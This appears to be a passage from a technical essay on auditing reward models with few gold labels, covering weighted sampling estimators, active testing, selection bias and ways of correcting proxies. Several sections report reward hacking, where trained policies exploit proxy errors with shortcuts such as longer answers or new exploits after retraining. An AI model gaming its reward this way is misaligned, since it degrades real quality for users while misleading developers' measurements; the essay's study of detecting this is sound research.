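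Evidence on mixing model families is inconsistent. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. But on Hossain and colleagues' main benchmark, frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. Adding five weaker, open-weight judges to six frontier ones had a larger effect, raising the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so much of the new disagreement would come from their mistakes rather than the stronger judges' errors.

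### High and low scores, with and without agreement

Disagreement is more useful when combined with the score. Suppose again that four models have a shared error variance of 0.5, and that gold values are normal with a variance of 1. Of the outputs, 90% are familiar, with an individual error variance of 0.1, and 10% are unfamiliar, with an individual error variance of 4.1. Individual error variance still averages 0.5, but the models now mostly agree on familiar outputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The table applies the regressional formula to each kind of output.

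| Average score U | Expected gap where models mostly agree | Expected gap where models mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The rule works well for high-scoring outputs on which the models disagree, because they have the largest expected gap. In the pool of eight, answer C is an example, with scores of 10, 4 and 7 and a gap of 3.

Low-scoring outputs with the same disagreement are the most underrated. Labeling them can show that the proxy gives good work low scores, but it reveals little about overrating. An auditor who selects by disagreement alone will label these outputs as often as the high-scoring ones, and middling outputs far more often. In this example, about 94% of the disputed outputs score between −3 and 3. The average gap among all disputed outputs is zero, the same as in the rest of the pool.

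When all the reward models give an output a low score, it is usually a low priority for auditing, because its expected gap is negative and optimization makes it rarer. The models may still all score a good kind of answer too low, and labeling a few of these outputs could reveal that.

High-scoring outputs on which the reward models agree have a smaller expected gap than disputed ones, but they make up about 70% of the outputs scoring above 3. About 95% of their expected gap comes from error the models share, compared with a third for disputed outputs with the same score, so averaging over more models would barely reduce the gap for outputs on which the models agree.

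The expected gap of 1.0 also assumes that shared errors are no larger on these outputs than elsewhere. If optimization produces a feature that every model overrates, such as the longer summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the gap can grow without disagreement increasing. Every model can then give an excellent answer and a successful exploit the same score. An auditor can use disagreement to give some outputs a higher inclusion probability, but high-scoring outputs on which the models fully agree still need gold labels.

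## How does targeting bias the average gap, and can the bias be removed?

An audit that favours high-scoring or disputed outputs produces a sample that isn't representative of the pool. Suppose a pool holds a million outputs. The 10,000 in the top 1% by score have an average gap of 3, with a standard deviation of 2. The other 990,000 have an average gap of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The pool's true average gap is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.525. The auditor has m = 200 gold labels and uses 100 on randomly chosen outputs from each group.

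A plain average of the 200 gaps will be near (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75, more than three times the true figure. Its standard error is only 0.11, so a 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.0, well above the true value. Collecting more labels with the same split would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 1.75.

The auditor can remove the bias by averaging each group separately and weighting the two averages by their groups' shares of the pool, 0.01 and 0.99. Over repeated audits, this estimate averages 0.525. But its standard error is 0.099, compared with 0.074 for a uniform audit with the same number of labels, because 99% of the pool gets only half of the labels. The auditor would need about 360 labels, split the same way, to match the uniform audit's precision.

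In return, the auditor learns far more about the top group. A uniform audit puts about two labels there, so the standard error of the group's average gap is about 1.4, which is too large to reliably distinguish a gap of 3 from one of 0.5. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.2.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

Weighting by group size is a special case of inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians also call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The auditor divides each labelled gap by that output's inclusion probability, sums the results and divides by the pool size. In the example, the inclusion probability in the top group is 100/10,000, so each label there represents 100 outputs. Each label in the rest of the pool represents 9,900. The expected total is 100 × 100 × 3 + 100 × 9,900 × 0.5 = 525,000, or 0.525 per output.

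The proof that this estimate is unbiased takes two lines. Let π be an output's inclusion probability. The output adds gap/π to the total if the auditor labels it and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is

π × (gap/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = gap.

Adding this up over all the outputs gives the pool's total gap. The proof needs no assumptions about how the proxy's errors arise, and it holds even if labelling one output affects the chance of labelling another. However, the auditor must know every output's inclusion probability, and none can be zero.

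An audit of only the top k scores breaks the second condition, because every output below the cut has an inclusion probability of zero. Suppose the auditor labels only the top 1% and finds an average gap of 3. If the other outputs average −1, the pool's average is −0.96, and if they average 2, it is 2.01. The auditor would have the same labels in both cases, and so can't tell which average is right by reweighting them. METR filled in missing labels of this kind by assuming that maintainers would reject every failing patch.

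An auditor who browses a pool and labels whatever looks suspicious breaks the first condition, because nobody can tell afterwards how likely the auditor was to pick each output.

Very small inclusion probabilities are valid but risky, because a single label can then dominate the estimate. Drawing a fixed share of the labels uniformly from the whole pool limits this risk. If that share is one half, every output has at least half the inclusion probability it would have in a uniform audit, so no label counts for more than twice what it would there. In general, a uniform share τ limits the relative weight to 1/τ and the variance of the weighted total to about 1/τ times what uniform sampling would give. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose τ from past data when they have some, and use one half when they decide on labels one at a time.

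### The best allocation for the pool's average

The even split was a poor choice for estimating the pool's average. Suppose a group makes up a fraction W of the pool, its gaps have a standard deviation of σ, and it receives k labels. It contributes W²σ²/k to the variance of the estimate, and one more label reduces that contribution by about W²σ²/k². If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, moving a label to the first group would lower the variance. The reductions are therefore equal at the best split, called Neyman allocation, which makes k proportional to Wσ.

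In the example, Wσ is 0.02 for the top group and 0.99 for the rest, so the top group should get about 4 of the 200 labels. The standard error is then 0.071, barely better than the 0.074 from a uniform audit, which could match it with 214 labels. The top 1% of outputs has little influence on the average, even though its gaps are six times as large.

Extreme errors in the top group change this. If the group's standard deviation were 50, the best split would give it 67 labels, a third of the total, and the standard error would be 0.11, compared with 0.36 for a uniform audit. An auditor needs some preliminary labels from the top group to find out whether its errors are that extreme.

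### Using a prediction of the gap

An auditor can also predict each output's gap before labelling, for example with a calibration curve from an earlier audit. The estimate is then the average prediction over the whole pool plus a correction, which is the inverse-probability-weighted average of the actual gap minus the predicted gap. By the same proof, the correction removes the predictions' bias on average, even if the predictions are bad, provided the auditor finalizes them before seeing the labels used to correct them.

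If the auditor labels each of N outputs independently, and f is an output's predicted gap, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) · Σ (gap − f)² · (1/π − 1).

Zrnic and Candès show that the best inclusion probability is proportional to the root mean square of the prediction error, by the same reasoning as for the two groups. Without a prediction, f is zero, so the inclusion probability should be proportional to the root mean square of the gap itself.

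In the running example, the root-mean-square gap is 3.6 in the top group and 1.1 elsewhere. An auditor without predictions should therefore label top outputs about 3.2 times as often as others, or about 6 labels in the top group. If the auditor predicts each group's average gap correctly, the remaining errors are 2 in the top group and 1 elsewhere, and the top group should get about 4 labels, as in Neyman allocation. A prediction reduces the need for targeting because it accounts for the large but predictable part of the gap.

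In the normal regressional model, predicting the gap from the score removes the need for targeting. When both variances are 1, the expected gap is half the score, and actual gaps scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.71 at every score. Without a prediction, the auditor should label an output with the top group's average score about 2.8 times as often as one with the overall average score. Once the auditor predicts half the score for every output, the remaining errors have the same spread at every score, so uniform sampling is best for estimating the average gap. With 200 uniform labels, this prediction reduces the standard error from 0.071 to 0.050, as much as doubling the number of labels would.

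Targeting can then improve the estimate of the average only if the gap becomes less predictable at high scores, as it does in the two-group example.

### When the target is the gap under best-of-n

The pool's average gap describes a policy that returns outputs without selecting among them. In the average gap under best-of-n, an output that scores above a fraction r of the pool has n · r^(n−1) times the weight it has in the pool's average, because this is the density of the winners' ranks at r. The top 1% supplies 47% of best-of-64 winners, so its large gaps strongly affect the best-of-64 average.

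The table compares ways of dividing the 200 labels in the running example. It uses a simplified case in which the average gap and its scatter are the same at every rank within a group. The average gap under best-of-64 is then 0.474 × 3 + 0.526 × 0.5, or about 1.69.

| Labels in the top 1% | Standard error, pool average | Standard error, top 1% average | Standard error, gap under best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
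| About 2 (uniform) | 0.074 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 129 | 0.118 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 200 | no estimate | 0.14 | no estimate |

The even split is worse than uniform sampling for estimating the pool's average, but six times as precise for estimating the gap under best-of-64. The best split puts 129 labels in the top 1% for estimating the best-of-64 gap and 4 for estimating the pool's average.

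A more general comparison doesn't need the two groups. The auditor can weight a uniform sample by n · r^(n−1) to imitate a sample of winners, but most of the labels then get almost no weight. The effective sample size is the number of labels on actual winners that would give the same precision. For weights w, it is (Σw)²/Σw², if the gap scatters equally at every rank. Over uniformly distributed ranks, w averages 1 and w² averages n²/(2n − 1), so m uniform labels are worth about

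m · (2n − 1)/n².

With m = 200, that is 88 labels at n = 4, 24 at n = 16, 6 at n = 64 and fewer than 2 at n = 256.

If the gap is equally unpredictable at every rank, the best inclusion probability for this target is proportional to r^(n−1). The auditor can achieve this by running best-of-n on random prompts and labelling the winners. For n = 64, probably none of the 200 labels would fall in the bottom 90%, so they would provide almost no information about the pool's average.

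A mixed sample estimates both the pool's average gap and the gap under best-of-64 reasonably well. Suppose the auditor draws 100 outputs uniformly and 100 from best-of-64 winners, and weights all 200 by their combined inclusion probabilities. Under the same assumption of equal scatter, and if the auditor can predict the average gap at each rank well, the sample estimates the pool's average at least as precisely as 100 uniform labels would, and the gap under best-of-64 at least as precisely as 100 labels on winners would.

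### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applied the same ideas to estimating the average loss of image classifiers from few labels. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is and corresponds to the gap. The method chooses outputs to label one at a time, at random but with unequal probabilities, and never labels the same one twice. The probabilities can depend on labels already collected.

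Suppose the pool contains N items and the method draws label number t, out of m, with probability q from the items still unlabelled. The weight on that label is

1 + (N − m)/(N − t) · (1/((N − t + 1) · q) − 1).

If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − t + 1) and the weight is 1. In a large pool, an item three times as likely to be picked as average gets a weight of about one third. If the auditor labels the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exact.

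The ideal probability is proportional to the loss. Every weighted loss would then be equal, so one label would give the exact average. This only partly applies to gaps, because they can be positive or negative. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so the method predicts them with a separate model, called a surrogate.

The method's success depended on the choice of surrogate. In a clothing-image test with only 250 training images, Kossen and colleagues got worse estimates using the tested classifier's own uncertainty than using uniform sampling, because the classifier was confident about some predictions that were badly wrong. A random forest, a simpler kind of model that makes different mistakes, gave the best results in that test.

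On larger image sets, the surrogates were ensembles, which detected most of the confident mistakes that the classifier's own uncertainty had missed. With these ensembles, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the two easier datasets, and about half as many on the hardest. Five small networks together beat a single bigger one, so adding networks seemed to help more than enlarging one.

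These results support using an ensemble to set inclusion probabilities, but not choosing items by disagreement alone. The surrogates predicted the whole expected loss, including the part due to irreducible noise. When the researchers instead chose items by mutual information, which measures only how much plausible versions of a model disagree, the estimates were worse than with the classifier's simple uncertainty. Mutual information is popular for choosing training data because it ignores noise that more training can't remove, but that noise still contributes to the average loss an auditor wants to measure.

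A surrogate can also supply the estimate directly. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) trained a surrogate to predict the loss of every item and averaged the predictions, without inverse-probability weights. With this method, poor early choices of items to label stop affecting the estimate once the surrogate improves, and the auditor can choose items by any rule, including a deterministic one. The method beat weighted active testing on image classification. However, if the surrogate is wrong about a region with no labels, nothing corrects the error. An auditor who labels only the top scores could use a surrogate to predict the losses for the rest of the pool, but the result for those items would be an assumption.

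### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute for large models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* by giving a language model labelled examples in its prompt and not updating it afterwards. The surrogate could be smaller than the model being tested, and the method could choose good items to label without running the tested model on them. It still estimated performance more accurately than standard practice with fewer labels.

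*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then found that weighted active testing didn't carry over to models that write out full answers. On four benchmarks with 100 labels each, two adapted versions failed to beat uniform sampling. The paper attributes this to the weights. The surrogate was often confident where the tested model was not, so those items had small inclusion probabilities, and the few that were labeled had very large weights.

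Their alternative again groups the outputs. A weaker model answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. It then picks outputs to label uniformly at random within each group, at least one per group, and weights the groups by size. Every output in a group has the same chance of being labeled, so no single output can receive an extreme weight.

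With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, about what 97 uniform labels would achieve. The average saving in labels was 22.9%. The method deliberately stays close to uniform sampling. Its allocation formula adds a constant of 0.75 to an uncertainty term that can't exceed 0.5, so it usually labels the most uncertain group at no more than 1.7 times the rate of the least uncertain one.

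### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès wanted a confidence interval as well as an estimate. They tested the prediction-based estimator described above on three datasets and counted how many labels it needed to reach a given interval width. The table compares the estimator with two methods that sample labels uniformly. One uses the labels alone, and the other, called prediction-powered inference, adds the same predictions.

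| Quantity estimated | Labels saved against uniform labels alone | Labels saved against uniform labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's post-election messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's post-election messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

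In the first row, a survey that needed 100 labels without predictions would need roughly 20 with predictions and uniform sampling, and 15 with predictions and targeting. For three of the four quantities, most of the reduction in labels came from the predictions. An auditor with a good calibration curve may therefore gain more from using it in the estimate than from using it to choose outputs.

Targeting by the model's uncertainty was less efficient than uniform sampling when the model was poor, as in a further test on the survey data that used a model trained on only 10 labelled responses. Updating the model after every 100 new labels fixed the problem. For Biden's approval, targeting with the updated model needed about 40% fewer labels than targeting with the original model and about 30% fewer than uniform sampling.

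A variation on the running example shows why poor uncertainty scores can do so much harm. Suppose the top group's average gap is 30, which makes the true overall average 0.795. The ensemble's members share an error on this group, so its uncertainty scores there are low, and the auditor gives these outputs a tenth of the inclusion probability they would have in a uniform audit. About 82% of such audits would include no output from the top group, and their estimates would be near 0.5. An audit that included one would give it ten times the usual weight, producing an estimate near 2. The estimates are unbiased because they average 0.795, but a single audit is almost certain to be misleading.

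### Repairs for poor uncertainty scores

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, adjust the share of uniform sampling to the quality of the uncertainty scores. For a range of designs between pure targeting and pure uniform sampling, their method calculates the largest variance that could result if the estimated errors were wrong by a limited amount. It then picks the design with the smallest worst-case variance. The chosen design is closer to uniform when the scores are less trustworthy.

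In a simulated example with 1,400 labels, errors were about twice as large in one region as in another, but the uncertainty scores implied a ratio of five. Targeting by these scores made the labels only as informative as 1,213 uniformly sampled ones, a loss of 13%. The robust method made them as informative as 1,491, a gain of 6.5%. On real text-annotation tasks, the researchers used GPT-4o's stated confidence as the score. The model was often overconfident, so pure targeting frequently produced wide intervals, while the robust method was almost never worse than uniform sampling. The robust method's guarantee applies to large samples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how much error the auditor allows for in the scores.

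Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, keep the uncertainty scores but learn how strongly the inclusion probability should depend on them. They restrict the probability to a smooth function of the score and choose the function with the lowest estimated variance. One badly wrong score then can't produce an extreme probability by itself.

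When they compared rates of enlarged hearts in younger and older patients from chest X-rays, each label was equivalent to nearly three uniform labels used without predictions. On a harder task with breast cancer images, targeting in proportion to uncertainty was barely better than uniform labels alone, but the smooth curve still helped. In a simulation with about 2,000 labels, their method was equivalent to 3,500 uniform labels when it had the true uncertainties and 2,750 when it had to estimate them. These multiples look larger than those of Li and colleagues partly because they compare against uniform labels alone, whereas Li and colleagues used the predictions in their uniform baseline too.

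*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can choose any unlabelled output at each step and updates its predictions as labels arrive. The earlier sequential method considered outputs in a fixed order and could never return to one it had skipped. The new method's estimate is unbiased at every sample size if each step's predictions and selection probabilities depend only on earlier labels. Every remaining output must also keep a minimum selection probability, set as a fixed fraction of the uniform probability.

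Across eight datasets, this was more efficient than the earlier sequential method in the vast majority of settings. Comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, were mixed, and in some settings the extra adaptivity reduced precision. Wu and colleagues found that their original formula sometimes underestimated the variance when labels were few, which made the confidence intervals too narrow, so they added a correction. An auditor with 200 labels would probably have the same problem with any heavily weighted estimate. If the sample contains none of the rare outputs with large gaps, the interval will not account for the variance they add.

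### Reporting only the worst category

Weighting corrects for the auditor's choice of outputs to label, but not for their choice of results to report. Suppose the pool has ten categories of task, and in each the gap has a true average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 across outputs. The auditor labels 20 random outputs per category and reports only the category with the largest average gap. That average will be about 0.84, even though no category is worse than the others. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the auditor has selected the category whose average was most inflated by noise.

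Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in experiments that compare several treatments and report the best. They separate two errors that auditors could also confuse. The reported gap may exceed the true gap of the category the auditor picked, or the true gap of the category that is really the worst. The two errors differ by how much larger the true gap is in the worst category than in the picked one. The first error matters to a developer who wants to know how much the reported category's gap is overstated, and the second to one who wants to know how large the gap gets in any category.

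No single method was best for every purpose in their simulations. When the treatments were nearly equal, choosing the winner with one part of the data and estimating its value with another worked best. When one treatment was far ahead, the uncorrected estimate was best, since noise rarely changed the winner. The uncorrected estimate would also be best in an audit where one category had an average gap of 3 and the rest averaged 0.5. For choosing the winner rather than estimating its value, using all the data without a correction worked best.

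Unlike someone analyzing a finished experiment, an auditor can collect new labels where they are needed. With ten categories and 200 labels, the auditor could label 10 outputs in each, pick the category with the largest average gap, and use the other 100 labels there. The average of only those new labels has no selection bias and a standard error of 0.1. The choice of category is less reliable, though, because it is based on only 10 labels per category.

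If there is no budget for new labels, the report should at least give the number of categories compared. With twenty categories and 10 labels in each, the worst category would have a measured average gap of about 1.09, more than double the true value of 0.5.

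## What happens when the audited labels are used to correct the proxy?

A developer can use gold labels to rescale the proxy's scores, to limit how strongly the model is optimized, or to retrain the reward model. Rescaling removes the average overstatement at each score but usually doesn't change the ranking of the outputs. Limiting optimization keeps the model away from the scores at which the proxy fails. Retraining can help the proxy distinguish outputs that it used to confuse.

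### Rescaling the scores

In the normal example where both variances are 1, Smith and Winkler's correction halves every score, which removes the regressional gap but keeps the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n depends only on the ranks of the scores, so rescaling the scores without changing their order can't change which output it picks.

A correction fitted to the audited labels may give different outputs the same score. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve to the labels that never falls as the proxy score rises. Where the gold labels fall, the method averages the labels of neighbouring outputs until the curve is level. With labels on all eight answers in the earlier pool, it would give A and B the same corrected score of 6.5, the average of their gold values of 5 and 8. Best-of-8 would then choose between them at random instead of always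 returning A, unless the software breaks ties by the original score. In that case A still wins, and its corrected score is 1.5 too high.

Reordering the outputs requires information beyond the score. The version Landesberg and Narayan recommend can also use the answer's length, because language-model judges often give long answers higher scores regardless of quality. A long answer can then fall below a shorter one that originally scored lower.

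Reinforcement learning responds to the size of the scores as well as their order. Under exponential reweighting, halving every score has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves less. The original version of GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which cancels the halving. A correction that flattens the top of the curve affects both methods, because raising the proxy score further no longer raises the reward.

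### Stopping earlier

Developers can use gold labels from a range of score ranks to estimate the best n for best-of-n sampling, as in Gui and colleagues' budget cap. A cap improves quality only if gold values decline among the highest-scoring outputs. If noise is the only problem, going from best-of-64 to best-of-4 in the normal example reduces the expected gap between proxy score and gold value from 1.66 to 0.73, but it also lowers the expected gold value by the same amount.

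In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to keep an earlier checkpoint. In the medical run with a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end, so it didn't show this decline.

They also tested a stopping signal that needs no gold labels. The policy writes answers with the rubric (the grading checklist) in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely the policy is to produce the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

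Even stopping training at the perfect moment can't do better than the proxy's best checkpoint. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to act as a clinical counsellor. Its score on a benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In a second run, a language model regularly checked the training outputs for shortcuts, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for each one from the proxy reward. This run peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

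### Do errors among the best outputs matter most?

A developer with few labels has to decide which of the proxy's errors to correct. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) argues for correcting the ranking of the best outputs. Its theorem gives each output a gold rank from 0 to 1 and assumes that the proxy only rearranges these ranks. Optimization then reweights outputs exponentially by their proxy rank u.

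The KL divergence depends only on β, because the proxy ranks are evenly spread however the proxy arranges the outputs. Let g(u) be the gold rank of the output at proxy rank u. The win rate, the optimized policy's chance of beating a random output from the starting policy, is the integral from 0 to 1 of

g(u) · βe^(βu) / (e^β − 1).

The factor after g(u) is the weight that optimization gives to proxy rank u. The top 10% of ranks receive 63% of the weight when β = 10 and over 99% when β = 50. These settings have KL divergences of 1.3 and 2.9 nats, about the same as best-of-9 and best-of-49 sampling. The table applies the formula to three proxies.

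| Proxy's ranking | Win rate at 1.3 nats | Win rate at 2.9 nats | Limit as KL grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Top 10% correct, the rest reversed | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Top 10% reversed, the rest correct | 89% | 92% | 90% |

At 2.9 nats, ranking the top 10% correctly is nearly enough, even if the proxy reverses the order of everything else. But at 1.3 nats it is far from enough, and reversing the top 10% lowers the win rate by only one point. Errors among the best outputs therefore cause most of the loss in win rate only when optimization is strong enough to concentrate on those outputs. The loss also depends on how much of the top is misranked. If the proxy reverses the top half, the win rate eventually falls to 50%, which is no better than the starting policy.

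The theorem assumes a fixed misranking with no noise, so two outputs of equal quality always get equal scores. Under this assumption, if a proxy ranks the top 10% correctly, no mediocre output appears in that group. Noise in real proxies lifts some mediocre outputs to the top, a regressional error that the theorem doesn't cover. Keeping these outputs out may be harder than ordering the best ones.

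### Refining rubrics on top-scoring answers

The same paper tested the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against it during training. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two answers and added or revised criteria to distinguish them. In the repeated version, the researchers scored a pool of answers with the current rubric, gave GPT-4.1 the top two, and then did the same with the revised rubric.

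Qwen3-8B-Base was trained against each set of rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubrics | General prompts | Health prompts | Finance prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
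| Refined on four pairs from a stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four pairs from varied strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The cleanest evidence that better answers make better corrections is in the single-pair rows, where the difference is 3 to 4 points. The remaining gains came from more pairs and more variety. No run used four pairs from the weaker model, so it's unclear how much of those gains required excellent answers.

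The final rubrics also agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, compared with 40.3% for the initial rubrics. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. On pairs of weaker answers, agreement rose less, from 66.2% to 69.8%. During longer training in health and finance, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality.

GPT-4.1 both supplied the corrections and judged the results. The researchers used the same model for both roles to rule out differences in preference between the corrector and the judge. But if GPT-4.1 is biased toward some feature that doesn't improve answers, adding that feature to the rubrics would still raise the win rate. HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, provides a partial check. The score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351, so the improvement probably wasn't due only to such a bias.

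Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge, separate judges given the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Better labels for the existing criteria would not fix this, because the rubrics left out important kinds of failure.

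### Retraining in rounds

Developers can also retrain the reward model repeatedly on outputs from the latest policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* because their reward models had too little data at high scores. They compared two policies, each trained with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 human comparisons. The first reward model's comparisons all came from the original models, while the second's were split equally among the original models, best-of-n sampling and newly trained policies. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

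The highest-scoring outputs remained the hardest to judge. A later reward model trained on all the data agreed with people on 74% of comparisons from the original models, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the newest policies.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of such rounds. A single round gives a gold score of x(α − γ log x), where x is again the square root of the KL divergence. If the developer divides the same distance into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each, every round contributes

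(x/k)(α − γ log(x/k)).

Adding up the k rounds gives

x(α − γ log x + γ log k).

Retraining for k rounds therefore adds γ · x · log k to the gold score (β · d · log k in the paper's notation). Going from one round to two adds 0.69γx, and so does going from two to four.

In this analysis, fresh labels reduce the loss in the γ term, which comes mainly from extremal Goodhart, but don't change the α term, which reflects regressional Goodhart. Each new reward model is trained on outputs closer to the ones it will score, but it still makes noisy errors, and selection still favours outputs that those errors overrate.

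This result assumes that α and γ stay the same in every round and that the distances x/k add up to x. It also can't hold for every k, because it implies that if each round stopped at its own peak, k rounds would gain k times as much as one, however large k was. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short, and they left testing the assumptions to later work.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, using a larger reward model as the gold judge (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025). The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best method trained each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original version each round.

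This only partly tests the formula, because distances don't add up across rounds when the policy is restarted. When the researchers instead continued from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, the policy didn't recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. But each round was long enough for the policy to overoptimize, so shorter rounds might have worked better. The reward models also became more robust as labels accumulated, which casts doubt on the assumption that γ stays constant.

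### Measuring the corrected proxy

A correction looks better than it is when it is checked on the same labels used to fit it. Suppose the gap in the top 1% has a true average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and an auditor labels 20 of those outputs and by chance finds an average gap of 3.6. The developer subtracts 3.6 from the reported scores. The average gap on those 20 outputs is now exactly zero, as it would be however wrong the correction was, but across the whole top 1% it is −0.6.

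A reward model can memorize the labels it was trained on. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which predictions match every label exactly. An estimate that adds a correction for prediction errors then equals the average prediction, because the correction is zero.

The simplest solution is to reserve some labels for testing. With 200 labels, the developer might fit the correction on 150 and measure the remaining gap on the other 50. Cross-fitting uses every label for both fitting and testing. The developer divides the labels into five groups of 40, fits a correction on four groups, measures its errors on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used for testing. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports more stable results from this approach than from a single split.

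Landesberg and Narayan's estimate of average quality follows the same principle. It adds a correction to the average prediction, like the prediction-based estimate described earlier, but calculates each label's prediction error from a curve fitted without that label's group. Answers to the same prompt should be grouped together because they may share errors. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 70% to 89% of the time without the correction, but about 95% of the time when they added it and refitted the curve to resampled data.

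Cross-fitting takes little compute for a curve but a lot for a large reward model, which the developer would have to train several times. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one model and monitored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the monitoring model's scores were lower. This comparison can reveal overfitting to one half of the data, but Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may share errors, which only gold labels can reveal.

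Because of the optimizer's curse, a reserved sample loses its value if the developer uses it repeatedly to choose among corrections or checkpoints.

### Labelling the top again

Correcting the proxy changes which outputs score highest. In the pool of eight, a top-score audit labels A and B. If the developer replaces their scores with their gold values of 5 and 8, their gaps fall to zero. But the top two outputs are now B and C, and C is unlabeled with a gap of 3. The average gap at the top is therefore 1.5, while an estimate from the existing labels would be zero.

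Further training against the corrected proxy also changes the policy's outputs. Cross-fitting and reserved samples test the correction only on the pool that supplied the labels, so they don't show how well it will work on the new outputs. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling a small sample from each new policy to test whether the correction's average error is still zero. Passing this test doesn't prove that the highest scores are accurate, because overrated outputs at the top can cancel underrated ones lower down. They suggest also checking each tenth of the scores separately, though an average over the top tenth can still hide a failure confined to the top 1%.

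Baldo and colleagues show how a corrected proxy can fail again. Their original training data had roughly 30,000 comparisons, and they added about 15,000 aimed at the shortcuts they had found. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Most of the new policy's shortcuts differed from the earlier ones, so labels on the old top-scoring outputs could not have shown how common the new ones were.

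In each of their new comparisons, the preferred answer had to avoid the known shortcuts and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. The comparisons were therefore not gold labels, and they may have preserved the old model's other errors. Independent gold labels might have worked better, but the developer would still need new ones to check. Each new batch can serve both purposes if the developer measures the current proxy with it before adding it to the training data for the next one.
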